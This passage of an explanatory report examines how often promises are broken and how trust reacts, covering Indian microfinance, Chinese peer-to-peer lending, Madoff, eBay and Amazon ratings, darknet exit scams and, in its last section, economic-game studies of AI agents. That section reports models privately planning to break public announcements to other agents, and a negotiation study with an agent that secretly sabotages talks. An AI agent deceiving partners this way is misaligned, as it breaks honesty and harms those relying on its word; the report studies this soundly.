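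Microlending in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh collapsed in 2010 after a government order, not after a rise in defaults. Indian microlenders had typically written off about half a per cent of their loans in 2009, according to figures in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2018). On 15 October 2010, after newspapers had linked farmers' suicides to microfinance debts, the state government issued an emergency order. Lenders had to stop lending and collecting in each district until they had registered there, and could then collect only in public places. Nearly all borrowers in the state defaulted. In mid-November, *India Microcredit Faces Collapse From Defaults* (Polgreen and Bajaj, 2010) reported that politicians had encouraged them to do so.

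The government said it was protecting borrowers from high interest rates and harsh collectors. But the order capped interest at 100 per cent when lenders were charging about 30 per cent, and it did not restrict moneylenders. Breza and Kinnan write that many academics and officials think the main motive was to protect the state's own lending programme from competition. *Microfinance in India* (2011), which openly opposes the order, reports that new microfinance loans in the state fell from $1.13 billion to $1.9 million.

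The borrowers who stopped paying had different reasons. *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2011) describes some who wanted to pay but no longer saw a loan officer, others who were waiting for the government to say what they owed, and others who took the chance to keep the money. A lender's books would show the same default for all of them. Few of them can have planned to default when they borrowed, since the order came as a surprise.

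Once collections stopped, borrowers also had much less to gain by paying. Microlenders rely heavily on the prospect of another loan to get borrowers to repay, just as the prospect of repeat business keeps a self-interested shop honest. Borrowers who expect the lender to be gone by next year won't expect another loan, even if they pay now.

Borrowers in other states kept paying, even though many lenders were short of money and slow to make new loans. Executives at six lenders told Breza and Kinnan that loan officers reassured people by continuing to visit the villages and explaining the delays. The executives have reason to praise their own staff, but the lack of defaults outside the state is not in doubt.

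The banks, which had supplied about 80 per cent of the money that microlenders lent, largely refused to lend them more anywhere in India. Total microfinance lending in the country fell by about 20 per cent, or more than $1 billion. Lenders' return on their assets dropped from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent, according to MIX (2011), which collects data on the industry. In districts far from the crisis, people who had never defaulted lost access to credit because their lender had also lent in Andhra Pradesh. Breza and Kinnan estimate that daily wages for casual work fell by about 4 per cent in such districts compared with similar ones, so even villagers who had never borrowed lost income.

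Lending began to recover in 2013. By then, India's central bank had taken over regulation of these companies, so no other state could issue such an order. The banks had worried about politics as much as about borrowers, and removing the political risk helped to revive their lending.

### Peer-to-peer lending in China

At their height, thousands of Chinese peer-to-peer platforms let savers lend to strangers online. Many promised to repay savers even if the borrower didn't. Some had hardly any real borrowers. Ezubao had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people, mostly for projects that didn't exist, when the authorities shut it down around the turn of 2016.

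In June 2018, the head of China's banking regulator, Guo Shuqing, publicly advised savers to be suspicious of any return above 6 per cent and to be ready to lose everything if it was above 10. Credit was already tight, and a wave of lending platforms failed that summer. Savers asked for their money back or stopped making new loans. This ruined any platform that had been using new savers' money to repay old ones, and it badly hurt some that had only promised savers quicker repayment than their borrowers could manage. The regulators tightened the rules, and in November 2020 they announced that no platforms were still operating.

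The default rate before the collapse can't be reliably compared with the others here, because a platform that repays savers with its own money or other savers' deposits reports few losses until the money runs out. From the outside, this looks just like a strong sponsor supporting its fund. Savers could not tell which platforms were sound, so the honest ones faced Akerlof's problem, because paying lower, more realistic returns did not prove that a platform was honest.

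### What Madoff's fraud cost other advisers

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money, until his sons reported him to the authorities in December 2008. A court ordered $17 billion in restitution. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) examined how the news affected investment advisers who had nothing to do with him.

They took the names and addresses of more than 10,000 victims from court records and counted how many lived in each area. They then followed 3,951 advisers from 2006 to 2010, leaving out any that had invested with Madoff. If the fraud had damaged trust, clients in areas with many victims should have withdrawn more money from their advisers after 2008 than clients elsewhere.

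An adviser whose clients lived in states with one standard deviation more victims per head lost an extra 4.9 per cent of the assets it managed. Across all advisers, the extra withdrawals came to about $363 billion, or between $318 billion and $430 billion depending on the statistical model. For each dollar the direct victims lost, clients withdrew about $21 from advisers who had not taken the victims' money. At least 27 per cent of the withdrawn money went into bank accounts. Advisers with clients in the affected areas were over 40 per cent more likely to close, and the money hadn't come back four years later.

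The advisers in the study managed roughly $7 trillion in a typical year. Madoff had stolen the equivalent of about a quarter of 1 per cent of that, and clients withdrew about 5 per cent. That was a large reaction to a small breach rate, but it was not a collapse.

One likely reason is that most clients of an ordinary adviser own their investments separately. Those who stay lose nothing when another client withdraws, so they have no reason to hurry. Withdrawals were largest at advisers that resembled Madoff's firm, which pooled clients' money in private funds and offered no financial planning. Clients of pooled funds have more reason to fear one another's withdrawals, though they may also have been reacting to the resemblance. Clients withdrew hardly any money from advisers that helped them plan their finances. Gurun and colleagues take this as evidence that personal contact protects trust,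 although clients who want that kind of help may be more loyal anyway.

The news seems to have spread mostly by word of mouth. Many of the victims were Jewish, because Madoff had recruited through Jewish charities and clubs, and the withdrawals were concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. The rise in bank deposits faded within about ten miles of the victims' homes. If newspapers and television had spread the fear, it should have reached much further.

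The main difficulty is that the fraud came to light during the worst financial crisis in decades. Madoff's victims also lived in wealthy areas with older residents, who may have sold investments for other reasons. Gurun and colleagues compared advisers within the same state and year, matched them by the wealth, age and religion of the surrounding area, and allowed for falling house prices. The effect remained, and it didn't appear before December 2008. The $363 billion total is less certain than the effect itself, because it assumes that withdrawals rise in a straight line with the number of victims and that places without victims saw no loss of trust.

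### Markets that expect defaults

Credit card lenders can survive many defaults. Federal Reserve figures show that US banks wrote off between 4 and 5 per cent of their card balances in 2024, and more than 10 per cent at the worst point in 2010. Card lending continued in both years. If a bank charges about 21 per cent interest and borrows at 5 per cent, the loan formula gives a break-even default rate of about 13 per cent before running costs, even if the bank recovers nothing.

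High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, are loans to companies with weak credit. Over the long run, about 4 per cent of the companies that issue them default each year, by the rating agencies' counts. Lenders typically recover around 40 per cent of what they are owed, so the average annual loss is about 2.4 per cent of the money lent. To cover that loss, investors demand interest several percentage points above the rate on government bonds.

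Defaults in these markets are also not very surprising. A bank that expects 45 of 1,000 cardholders to default learns almost nothing from one more. Investors in money funds can learn much more from a single breach. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that the funds are safe, with a one in a thousand chance of breaking their promise each year, and see a 1 per cent chance that the funds are fragile and break it one year in ten. After one breach, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the funds are fragile at just over 50 per cent. The Reserve fund's 3-cent shortfall was a trivial loss, but it gave investors strong evidence that money funds were fragile.

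This supports the common explanation that investors and lenders absorb breaches they have expected and priced, but panic over those they haven't. It accounts for the difference between cards and money funds, but three cases don't fit it well. The losses of 2007 also surprised investors, but hardly any left, because the sponsors covered them. Madoff's fraud was a complete surprise, yet the great majority of money stayed with advisers. And in Andhra Pradesh, borrowers stopped paying because of a government order, not because anybody had mispriced their loans.

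High-yield bonds also had a severe shock in late 2008, when investors demanded over 20 percentage points more interest than on government debt and companies could barely sell new bonds. But holders of existing bonds couldn't ask the companies for their money back early. To get out early, they had to find a buyer, so prices fell until somebody was willing to buy. The default rate passed 10 per cent in 2009, yet investors who bought at the start of that year earned more than 50 per cent by the end of it, because prices had been low enough to make up for even heavier losses.

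Surprise therefore seems to do the most damage when people can still get all their money back but expect to lose some of it if they leave late. A lender to an AI agent's operator, or a customer who has paid the operator in advance, may be in that position. A buyer who pays only after delivery is not, and can wait to see whether the first breach was an accident.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of these defaults did not involve deception. A cardholder who loses a job can't pay, and Lehman did not borrow from the Reserve fund planning to go bankrupt. The only clear cases here of deception from the start are Madoff and platforms like Ezubao. The default rates that credit markets survive therefore include breaches for any reason, not just deceptive ones. Lenders can price the risk of bad luck because it doesn't respond to their plans, whereas a borrower who intends to cheat responds by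 borrowing as much as possible just before stopping payment.

Governments also influenced nearly every outcome. An official order started the collapse in Andhra Pradesh. The US government refused to rescue Lehman just before the run on money funds, and a Treasury guarantee slowed that run. None of the cases shows what the breaches would have done by themselves, and a figure such as 1.26 per cent is not a threshold for other markets.

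The cases are also famous because they ended badly. The rating agency Moody's counted 144 occasions between 1989 and 2003 when a sponsor had to support a money fund, according to Cipriani and colleagues. Hardly any investors noticed, and no run like the one in 2008 followed. Judging by the whole record, a small loss usually passes without a collapse, which is partly why investors were so unprepared for 2008.

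## What do online marketplaces show about the cost of a few broken promises?

Online marketplaces provide better evidence than loan defaults about how a single broken promise affects the party that broke it. Defaults tend to come in waves, mixed up with recessions and government orders, so the effect of any one default is hard to isolate. In online marketplaces, strangers make millions of small deals, many buyers report whether the goods arrived, and researchers can follow what happens to the seller.

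A seller on eBay promises to send the goods as described, and the buyer normally pays first. The two rarely trade again. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) followed 1,000 sellers for five months in 1999 and found that 89 per cent of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. A cheated buyer can't punish the seller much by staying away, so other buyers have to stay away too. eBay informs them by letting each buyer rate a purchase as positive, neutral or negative and publishing the results.

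In 1999, eBay scored sellers by subtracting the number of people who had left negative ratings from the number who had left positive ones. A seller with 100 positives and no negatives scored 100, and one with 100 positives and 3 negatives scored 97. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that the next sale would draw a complaint (a neutral or negative rating) 0.18 per cent of the time for the first seller and 0.53 per cent for the second. The second seller was about three times as risky, despite having almost the same score. For a newcomer with no ratings, the estimate was 1.91 per cent.

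The full record was useful to anyone who read it carefully. A buyer who used these estimates to skip the riskier half of listings would have avoided more than four-fifths of the problems buyers reported.

### Buyers who say nothing

Buyers reported very few problems. In a sample of 36,233 sales, they left 18,569 positive ratings, 62 neutral ones and 111 negative ones. Forty of the complaints came from buyers who had paid and received nothing, or about one sale in 900.

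But nearly half the buyers left no rating, and the breach rate depends heavily on what happened to them. The table shows the possible rates, assuming that everyone who left a positive rating was satisfied.

| Silent buyers who had a problem | All sales with a problem |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10.1 per cent |

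Buyers who left no rating were probably less happy than those who did. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, treat it as established that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that many people leave a rating out of courtesy, much as they would say thank you, and that those with nothing nice to say tend not to leave one. eBay also encouraged unhappy buyers to settle the problem with the seller before leaving a negative rating. Some buyers never find out that a seller has cheated them, as with the deniable lies described earlier.

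Others may have feared retaliation, because sellers could rate buyers too. In 54 of the 89 sales where a buyer complained and the seller also left a rating, the seller's rating was neutral or negative. Some of these sellers may have had a genuine grievance, since a parcel lost in the post can annoy both sides. But buyers complained in only 0.07 per cent of sales where the seller had already praised them, compared with 0.81 per cent of sales where the seller was satisfied but had not rated first. Sellers who are quick to praise may also give better service, so the difference doesn't prove that praise discourages complaints.

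In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Maryam Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved as a result. Honest complaints can therefore change how sellers behave or which sellers stay, as well as what buyers know.

Resnick and Zeckhauser give an example of how much cheating could escape notice if buyers kept quiet. Suppose one sale in ten goes wrong by accident. Negative ratings were so rare that unhappy buyers would then be only about 3 per cent as likely to leave a negative rating as happy buyers would be to leave a positive one. A seller could cheat on half its sales and still collect about 30 positive ratings, on average, before its first negative. The one-in-ten figure may be much too high, but nobody could have ruled it out from the ratings.

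Sellers can also buy praise. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Typically, a recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back. The ratings of the roughly 1,500 products they tracked rose briefly, then fell once the sellers stopped buying reviews, and the share of one-star reviews went up. The buyers who left one-star reviews had presumably trusted the paid ones. This pattern was strongest for new products, which suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor goods rather than just trying to get good ones noticed.

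### What a good record is worth

Sellers with better records usually charge more, but that may be because they also take better photographs, answer questions faster or stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who traded in vintage postcards, had a feedback score of over 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to his established account and the other to a new one. Both had the same starting price, but he listed them in different weeks and with slightly different layouts so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

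Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 per cent of those listed under new ones. After allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 19 per cent. Part of the premium may have come from Swanson's old customers, who knew his service first-hand. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24 per cent of the bidders on his established account's lots and 11 per cent of those on the new accounts' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

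Even a small premium can deter cheating. A seller who takes $15 and never sends the postcards gains at most $15, which is what the premium brings in over about a dozen honest sales. Swanson listed dozens of lots a week, so cheating would have been foolish if one breach had ruined his reputation. But it's not clear that one breach would have hurt him much.

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods weren't as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair from an account with negatives and the other from an account without. The clean accounts sold 46 per cent of their lots and the others 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The account with negatives did better on price in 11 pairs, and the clean account did better in 9.

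A negative rating had no measurable effect on a new seller, although it should have been a serious warning. In the 1999 data, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings drew a complaint in 0.7 per cent of sales if nobody had complained before, and in 2.5 per cent if one person had. For sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, a single earlier complaint made no detectable difference to the complaint rate, as we would expect from Bayes' theorem.

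Thirty-five pairs are too few to detect a small effect, and the planted ratings were not very convincing because they gave no details and came from accounts with no ratings of their own. But Resnick and colleagues think the main reason is that most buyers never saw the planted ratings. The auction page showed only the net score, which barely changed, and buyers had to click on it to find the complaints. An early version of another eBay study, by Cabral and Hortaçsu, supports this explanation. It found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started showing it beside the score in 2003.

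### After the first negative rating

In the published version of that study, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) reconstructed the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sellers' sales grew by 5 per cent a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. At those rates, sales would double every 14 weeks before the rating and halve about every 8 weeks after it.

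A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than its first but did far less damage. A seller that already has one negative rating has less to lose from a breach than a seller with a clean record, so it has less reason to keep its promises. Buyers may also be more willing to complain about a seller after someone else has, which Resnick and Zeckhauser call stoning. In that case, negative ratings could arrive faster even if the seller broke its promises no more often than before.

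We can be less sure that the first negative rating caused the fall in sales. Cabral and Hortacsu find that sellers with worse reputations are more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers receive more negative ratings than usual just before they leave. A seller losing interest might list fewer items and pack them carelessly, so sales would fall and complaints would rise even if no buyer read the ratings. The postcard experiment excluded this possibility but had only 35 pairs of lots. A first public breach probably does reduce a seller's sales, but the drop from 5 to minus 8 per cent probably overstates the effect.

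Other estimates vary widely. Resnick and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies and found no consistent effect of negative ratings. In one study of collectible coins, a seller's third negative rating cut the price by 11 per cent, or about $19. A study of golf clubs found no significant effect from negative ratings, though sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more per sale than sellers with none.

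### When the buyer leaves the whole marketplace

These studies measure how much a breach hurts the seller who commits it. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used eBay's internal data to study how much it hurts everyone else.

Nosko and Tadelis first needed a better measure of how sellers treat buyers. The average seller in their data had 99.3 per cent positive ratings, and more than half had a perfect 100, so the public percentage was little use for telling sellers apart. Their alternative, the *effective percent positive*, is the number of positive ratings a seller receives divided by all its sales, including unrated ones.

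Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and 1 negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 200. Buyers see 99 per cent positive for both. The effective score, which divides positive ratings by sales, is 82.5 per cent for the first seller and 49.5 per cent for the second. If unhappy buyers tend to keep quiet, the second seller has probably let down more people. The average effective score was 64 per cent, and scores varied much more than the percentages buyers saw.

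Nosko and Tadelis then checked whether people who had joined eBay in 2011 came back after each purchase. Those who had bought from a seller with a low effective score were less likely to buy again from anyone on eBay. The effect was weaker for people who had already made many purchases. That makes sense if buyers judge the site by their own experience, since the more purchases they have made, the less one bad purchase affects their overall impression.

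Buyers couldn't have used the effective scores to choose sellers, because eBay didn't show how many sales had gone unrated. But bargain hunters, for example, might both prefer the kind of seller that scores badly and be less loyal to eBay. To rule out such explanations, Nosko and Tadelis ran an experiment on the live site. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, eBay's search results ranked sellers with good effective scores higher. Those buyers were more likely to return to eBay than buyers who saw the usual results.

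The effective score measures breaches only indirectly. An honest but slow seller may also get fewer positive ratings, so some buyers may have left the site because they were unimpressed rather than cheated. Either way, one seller's conduct led them to avoid the site's other sellers too.

Sellers therefore share a *collective reputation*, in which one member's breach counts against the others. Suppose a typical buyer would make another 20 purchases on a marketplace, one of them from the same seller, and each purchase would earn its seller $2 and the marketplace $1. If one in ten buyers who experience a breach leaves for good, each breach prevents two future purchases on average, which would have earned the sellers and the marketplace $6 in all. The seller that broke its promise loses only 20 cents of that, while the marketplace loses $2 and the other sellers lose $3.80.

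A seller that counts only its own losses will therefore break too many promises from everyone else's point of view. Even if it breaks few enough for buyers to keep dealing with it, the marketplace may be better off without it. Madoff's fraud similarly hurt advisers who had nothing to do with him, because their clients withdrew money.

### Where platforms draw the line

Marketplaces and card networks don't leave it to buyers to punish sellers. They also set limits on how often a seller may fail.

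eBay's *Global seller performance policy* allows defects in up to 2 per cent of a seller's transactions. According to eBay's *Standards overview*, a defect is either a sale that the seller cancelled or a dispute that eBay had to close because the seller hadn't resolved it. There is a separate limit of 0.3 per cent for unresolved disputes. Sellers who miss these standards may have to pay higher fees. To qualify as "Top Rated", a seller must keep its defects to 0.5 per cent.

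Amazon requires sellers to keep their order defect rate below 1 per cent over 60 days. Under the rules in force in March 2025, defects included one- and two-star ratings, successful claims under Amazon's guarantee, and card payments that buyers disputed because of bad service, according to Amazon's *Order defect rate*. Amazon may suspend sellers above the limit from selling goods they ship themselves.

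Card networks count disputes between customers and merchants. Visa (2025) adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes for the month and divides the total by the number of payments, counting only payments made without the card present, which are mostly online. On 1 April 2026, it lowered the rate it considers excessive from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Mastercard's first threshold is also 1.5 per cent, according to J.P. Morgan's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Program Guide* (a chargeback is a payment that the customer's bank takes back after a dispute). Mastercard moves merchants to a higher tier at 3 per cent and starts fining them in their second consecutive month over the limit.

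| Set by | What counts | Limit | Applies only if there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Seller cancellations and unresolved disputes | 2 per cent | Defects affecting more than 4 buyers |
| eBay | Unresolved disputes alone | 0.3 per cent | More than 2 disputes |
| Amazon | Low ratings, claims and service chargebacks | 1 per cent | No minimum given |
| Visa | Fraud reports and disputes | 1.5 per cent in most regions | At least 1,500 a month |
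| Mastercard | Chargebacks | 1.5 per cent | At least 100 a month |

These limits of between 1 and 2 per cent are administrative choices, so they don't show when trust in a seller collapses. Visa cut its limit by about a third overnight, but shoppers didn't become less forgiving when it did. Some Amazon sellers who exceed the company's limit can avoid suspension by passing a five-question quiz about the policy.

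eBay and Amazon also count different things toward their limits. On eBay, a seller that fails to deliver gets no defect if it refunds the buyer before eBay has to step in. On Amazon, a claim counts even if the seller refunds the buyer after the claim is filed. So a seller that often fails to deliver but always refunds the buyer could have no defects on eBay and face suspension on Amazon.

The minimum numbers also make a large difference. A merchant with 10,000 online payments and 1,400 disputes in a month has a dispute rate of 14 per cent but is below Visa's minimum for merchants. But Visa applies a stricter limit, starting at 0.5 per cent, to all the payments the merchant's bank handles, so the bank has its own reason to act. In eBay's examples for sellers, three unresolved disputes are enough to fail a seller with 100 sales but not one with 1,000.

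Minimums protect small sellers from bad luck. Suppose an Amazon seller breaks one promise in 200, half the permitted rate, and ships 50 orders in 60 days. It has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one defect, and a single defect would put its defect rate at 2 per cent, twice the limit.

Most buyers could tolerate far more breaches than these limits allow. A buyer who pays $15 for postcards they value at $20 gains $5 if the postcards arrive and loses $15 if they don't, so the break-even breach rate is 25 per cent. A money-back guarantee raises that rate. The platforms are probably stricter because they pay for some of the refunds, lose the buyers who leave, and know that many problems go unreported.

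### Cashing in a long record

A limit on the breach rate works poorly against a seller that keeps every promise until it is ready to cheat its buyers and disappear. This scheme is called an *exit scam*. The best-known examples come from darknet markets, which are websites that people can reach only with anonymity software and mostly use to buy drugs with cryptocurrency. A cheated buyer there can't go to court, so sellers depend almost entirely on their ratings.

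The ratings work surprisingly well. V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin, in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (2019), analysed more than 1.5 million sales and found that only a small share received bad ratings. As on eBay, vendors with bad ratings lost sales and were more likely to leave the market. Some of the praise may be as unreliable as it is on eBay, but the market could hardly have kept growing as it did if most parcels had never arrived.

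Suppose a vendor sells ten parcels a day at $100 each and makes $40 on each one. Buyers trust the vendor enough to pay in advance, and they expect to wait two weeks for delivery. If the vendor stops shipping but keeps taking orders, it can collect $14,000 before the complaints begin, and its ratings stay excellent until then. Earning that much honestly would take 35 days, so cheating pays if the vendor expects to close within five weeks anyway. If it had already delivered 3,000 parcels, its lifetime breach rate would still be only about 4.5 per cent, even though nobody who ordered in the last two weeks received their parcel.

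The operators of the marketplace face a much greater temptation. To protect buyers from dishonest vendors, many markets hold each payment until the parcel arrives. A market that takes a 4 per cent commission and holds payments for two weeks is holding the equivalent of 350 days of commission. Operators who think the police will probably shut them down within a year would make more by taking that money than by continuing to collect commission.

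In March 2015, the operators of Evolution, then the leading darknet market, closed the site and kept the money it was holding for buyers and vendors. Press reports put the amount at about $12 million. Evolution had been running for a little over a year, and people had left so much money with it because it had a record of releasing payments.

Total online drug sales continued to grow after the Evolution scam, as other sites quickly took over the business. Bhaskar and his co-authors find no evidence that the scam, or the earlier closure of the Silk Road markets, deterred buyers or vendors. Buyers may have had little choice, since street dealers often sold worse drugs. But total sales, unlike the data on individual buyers that Nosko and Tadelis had, don't show whether the people who lost money came back. Many of them may have left for good while newcomers who had never been cheated took their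 place.

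## How often do AI agents break their word to one another, and how do other agents react?

Researchers have mostly tested AI agents' promises in small economic games, where the payoffs are known and a breach is easy to spot. They have found breach rates from 0 to 99 per cent, because the rate depends on the game at least as much as on the model. Most of the models tested are no longer the newest, so each figure here describes one model at one time.

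### Promises the agents didn't choose

Suppose five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person eating it, and an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains $2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets a meal worth $5 more and pays $1.20 more, because the others pay the rest. So each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order.

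*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models on this game and five others in 2026. The researchers told each model what it and the other agents had announced, then asked what it would actually do. The average breach rate was the 56.6 per cent mentioned earlier. Rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

An agent that ignored its announcements would also have a high breach rate. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, so such an agent would match its announcement by chance half the time in the three two-choice games and one time in six in the three six-choice games. Its breach rates would be 50 and 83 per cent respectively, or 66.7 per cent overall. GPT-5 mini had exactly these rates in all six games, so its announcements gave a partner no information about what it would do. The average breach rate of 56.6 per cent suggests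 that announcements influenced the other models, but not much.

The researchers also sorted breaches by who gains from them. An agent had an *opportunity* for a type of breach if at least one action other than the one it announced would have that effect, assuming all the others did as they had announced. In one game, for example, five agents decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. Suppose an agent has announced that it will stay at home, and only one of the other four has announced that it will go. The first agent has an opportunity for a win-win breach, because it can go and enjoy itself without crowding the bar. If two others are going, a third would make the bar unpleasant for everyone there, including itself.

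| Type of breach | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9 per cent |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4 per cent |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7 per cent |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3 per cent |

One situation can offer several types of opportunity, so the shares don't add up to 100 per cent. The models took win-win opportunities almost twice as often as selfish ones. They may be somewhat reluctant to harm others, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games, which could explain part of the gap.

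The models' stated reasoning shows little sign of scheming. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and, for most models, found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of them. The models seem to have worked out which action would benefit them most and taken it.

The 56.6 per cent figure does not estimate how often agents break promises in ordinary use. Many of the announcements were promises that no self-interested agent would have made. The prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff, and they played each situation only once, so breaking a promise had no later consequences. The average also weights every combination of announcements equally, however unlikely it would be in practice.

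### Promises of their own

In *When Agents Lie*, also from 2026, the agents made their own promises. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. Each round had the three stages described earlier: the agents planned privately, publicly announced in turn what they would do, and acted after hearing all the announcements. They then saw what everyone had done and scored one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They could see these scores when planning the next round.

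The table shows average breach rates in groups of five copies of the same model, with 20 groups for each model and game.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49.3 per cent | 36.6 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2 per cent | 53.8 per cent | 10.1 per cent |
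| Volunteering for a job that someone must do | 29.2 per cent | 61.9 per cent | 65.7 per cent |
| Paying into a shared pool | 25.5 per cent | 19.8 per cent | 87.6 per cent |
| Joint work paid by the lowest effort | 15.3 per cent | 0 per cent | 25.0 per cent |

Every model kept some promises and broke others. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its promises about joint work but broke most of its promises about volunteering. In a game where the group's pay depends on the lowest effort any member makes, nobody gains by misleading the others, so even unenforced promises should be reliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke their promises least often in that game.

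Agents had usually planned their breaches. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement in about 79 per cent of breaches. In the restaurant game, this share was at least 98 per cent for every model. Breaches planned this way count as deceptive, as far as the written plans can be trusted.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteering game. If at least one agent volunteers, the others gain 1 each and the volunteer gets nothing. If nobody does, everyone loses 5. GPT-5.2 broke 29.2 per cent of its announcements but had planned only 4.5 per cent of those breaches, so its rate of deceptive breach was about 1.3 per cent. In most of the other cases, it seems to have changed its mind after hearing what the others intended to do. GPT-5.2 was much less deceptive here than in the shared-pool game, where it had planned 92 per cent of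 its breaches. A partner looking only at breach rates would conclude the opposite, because GPT-5.2 broke its word more often in the volunteering game.

Some groups became more honest with experience. Every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. GPT-5.2's breach rate in the same game never fell below 90 per cent. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent in the first round to about a third from the fourth round on.

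### Honest agents that don't cooperate

A breach rate can fall because agents start keeping generous promises or because they stop making them. In the shared-pool game, each of five agents has five tokens and decides how many to contribute. The pool grows by half and the agents split it equally, so each token contributed earns the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.3 to the agent that contributed it.

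In the first round, nearly every GPT-5.2 and Claude agent broke its promise. By the tenth, GPT-5.2's breach rate was 5 per cent and Claude's was 8 per cent. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about two tokens each, while the GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing, as they had announced. Both groups' announcements had become good predictors of their behaviour, but only the Claude agents had created much value.

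When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the restaurant game, both began by announcing that they would order cheap and then ordering expensive. By the fourth round, they were announcing that they would order expensive. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, although every agent earned 2.00 throughout.

The Llama agents did the reverse, announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They broke 98.4 per cent of their promises and earned 2.99 per round, close to 3.00, the most that each of the five diners can earn if all earn the same. The equilibrium payoff, which agents get if each orders what is best for itself, is 2.00. GPT-5.2 broke promises almost as often, but it announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and it earned exactly 2.00.

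The Llama agents nearly always ordered the opposite of what they announced, so other diners could have predicted their orders. The agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible, even though the breaches saved everyone money. A rule that cut off any agent with a high breach rate would have broken up the group with the best results in this game.

### What agents do about partners they distrust

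Trust scores were lower where breaches were more common. In the four combinations of model and game with breach rates above 85 per cent, the average score was 1.6 or lower, and in the four with rates below 20 per cent, it was at least 3.2. But agents don't necessarily protect themselves from partners they give low scores.

When a single Llama agent played the restaurant game with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that only Llama treats announcements as binding, so it orders a cheap dish when the others say they will, and pays for their expensive ones.

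This could explain Llama's loss to GPT-5.2, which broke 79 per cent of its promises in those games, but not Llama's larger loss to Claude, which broke only 14 per cent. The payoffs are consistent with the other four always ordering expensive and Llama ordering cheap 31 per cent of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Llama therefore lost most to agents that usually told it what they were going to do. Its trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.1 to 3.3 during the game.

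Llama agents didn't always do worse than the others. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.53. Nobody would have predicted this from the breach rates or the results with one Llama agent, so anyone combining models from different companies would need to test that particular mix.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, looked more closely at the gap between distrusting an agent and acting on that distrust. Five agents negotiate the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail but poses as an ordinary party. It doesn't have to break a promise to do this, but the others still have to judge it from its record. The same five agents negotiate 20 different projects, updating their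 trust in one another after each one.

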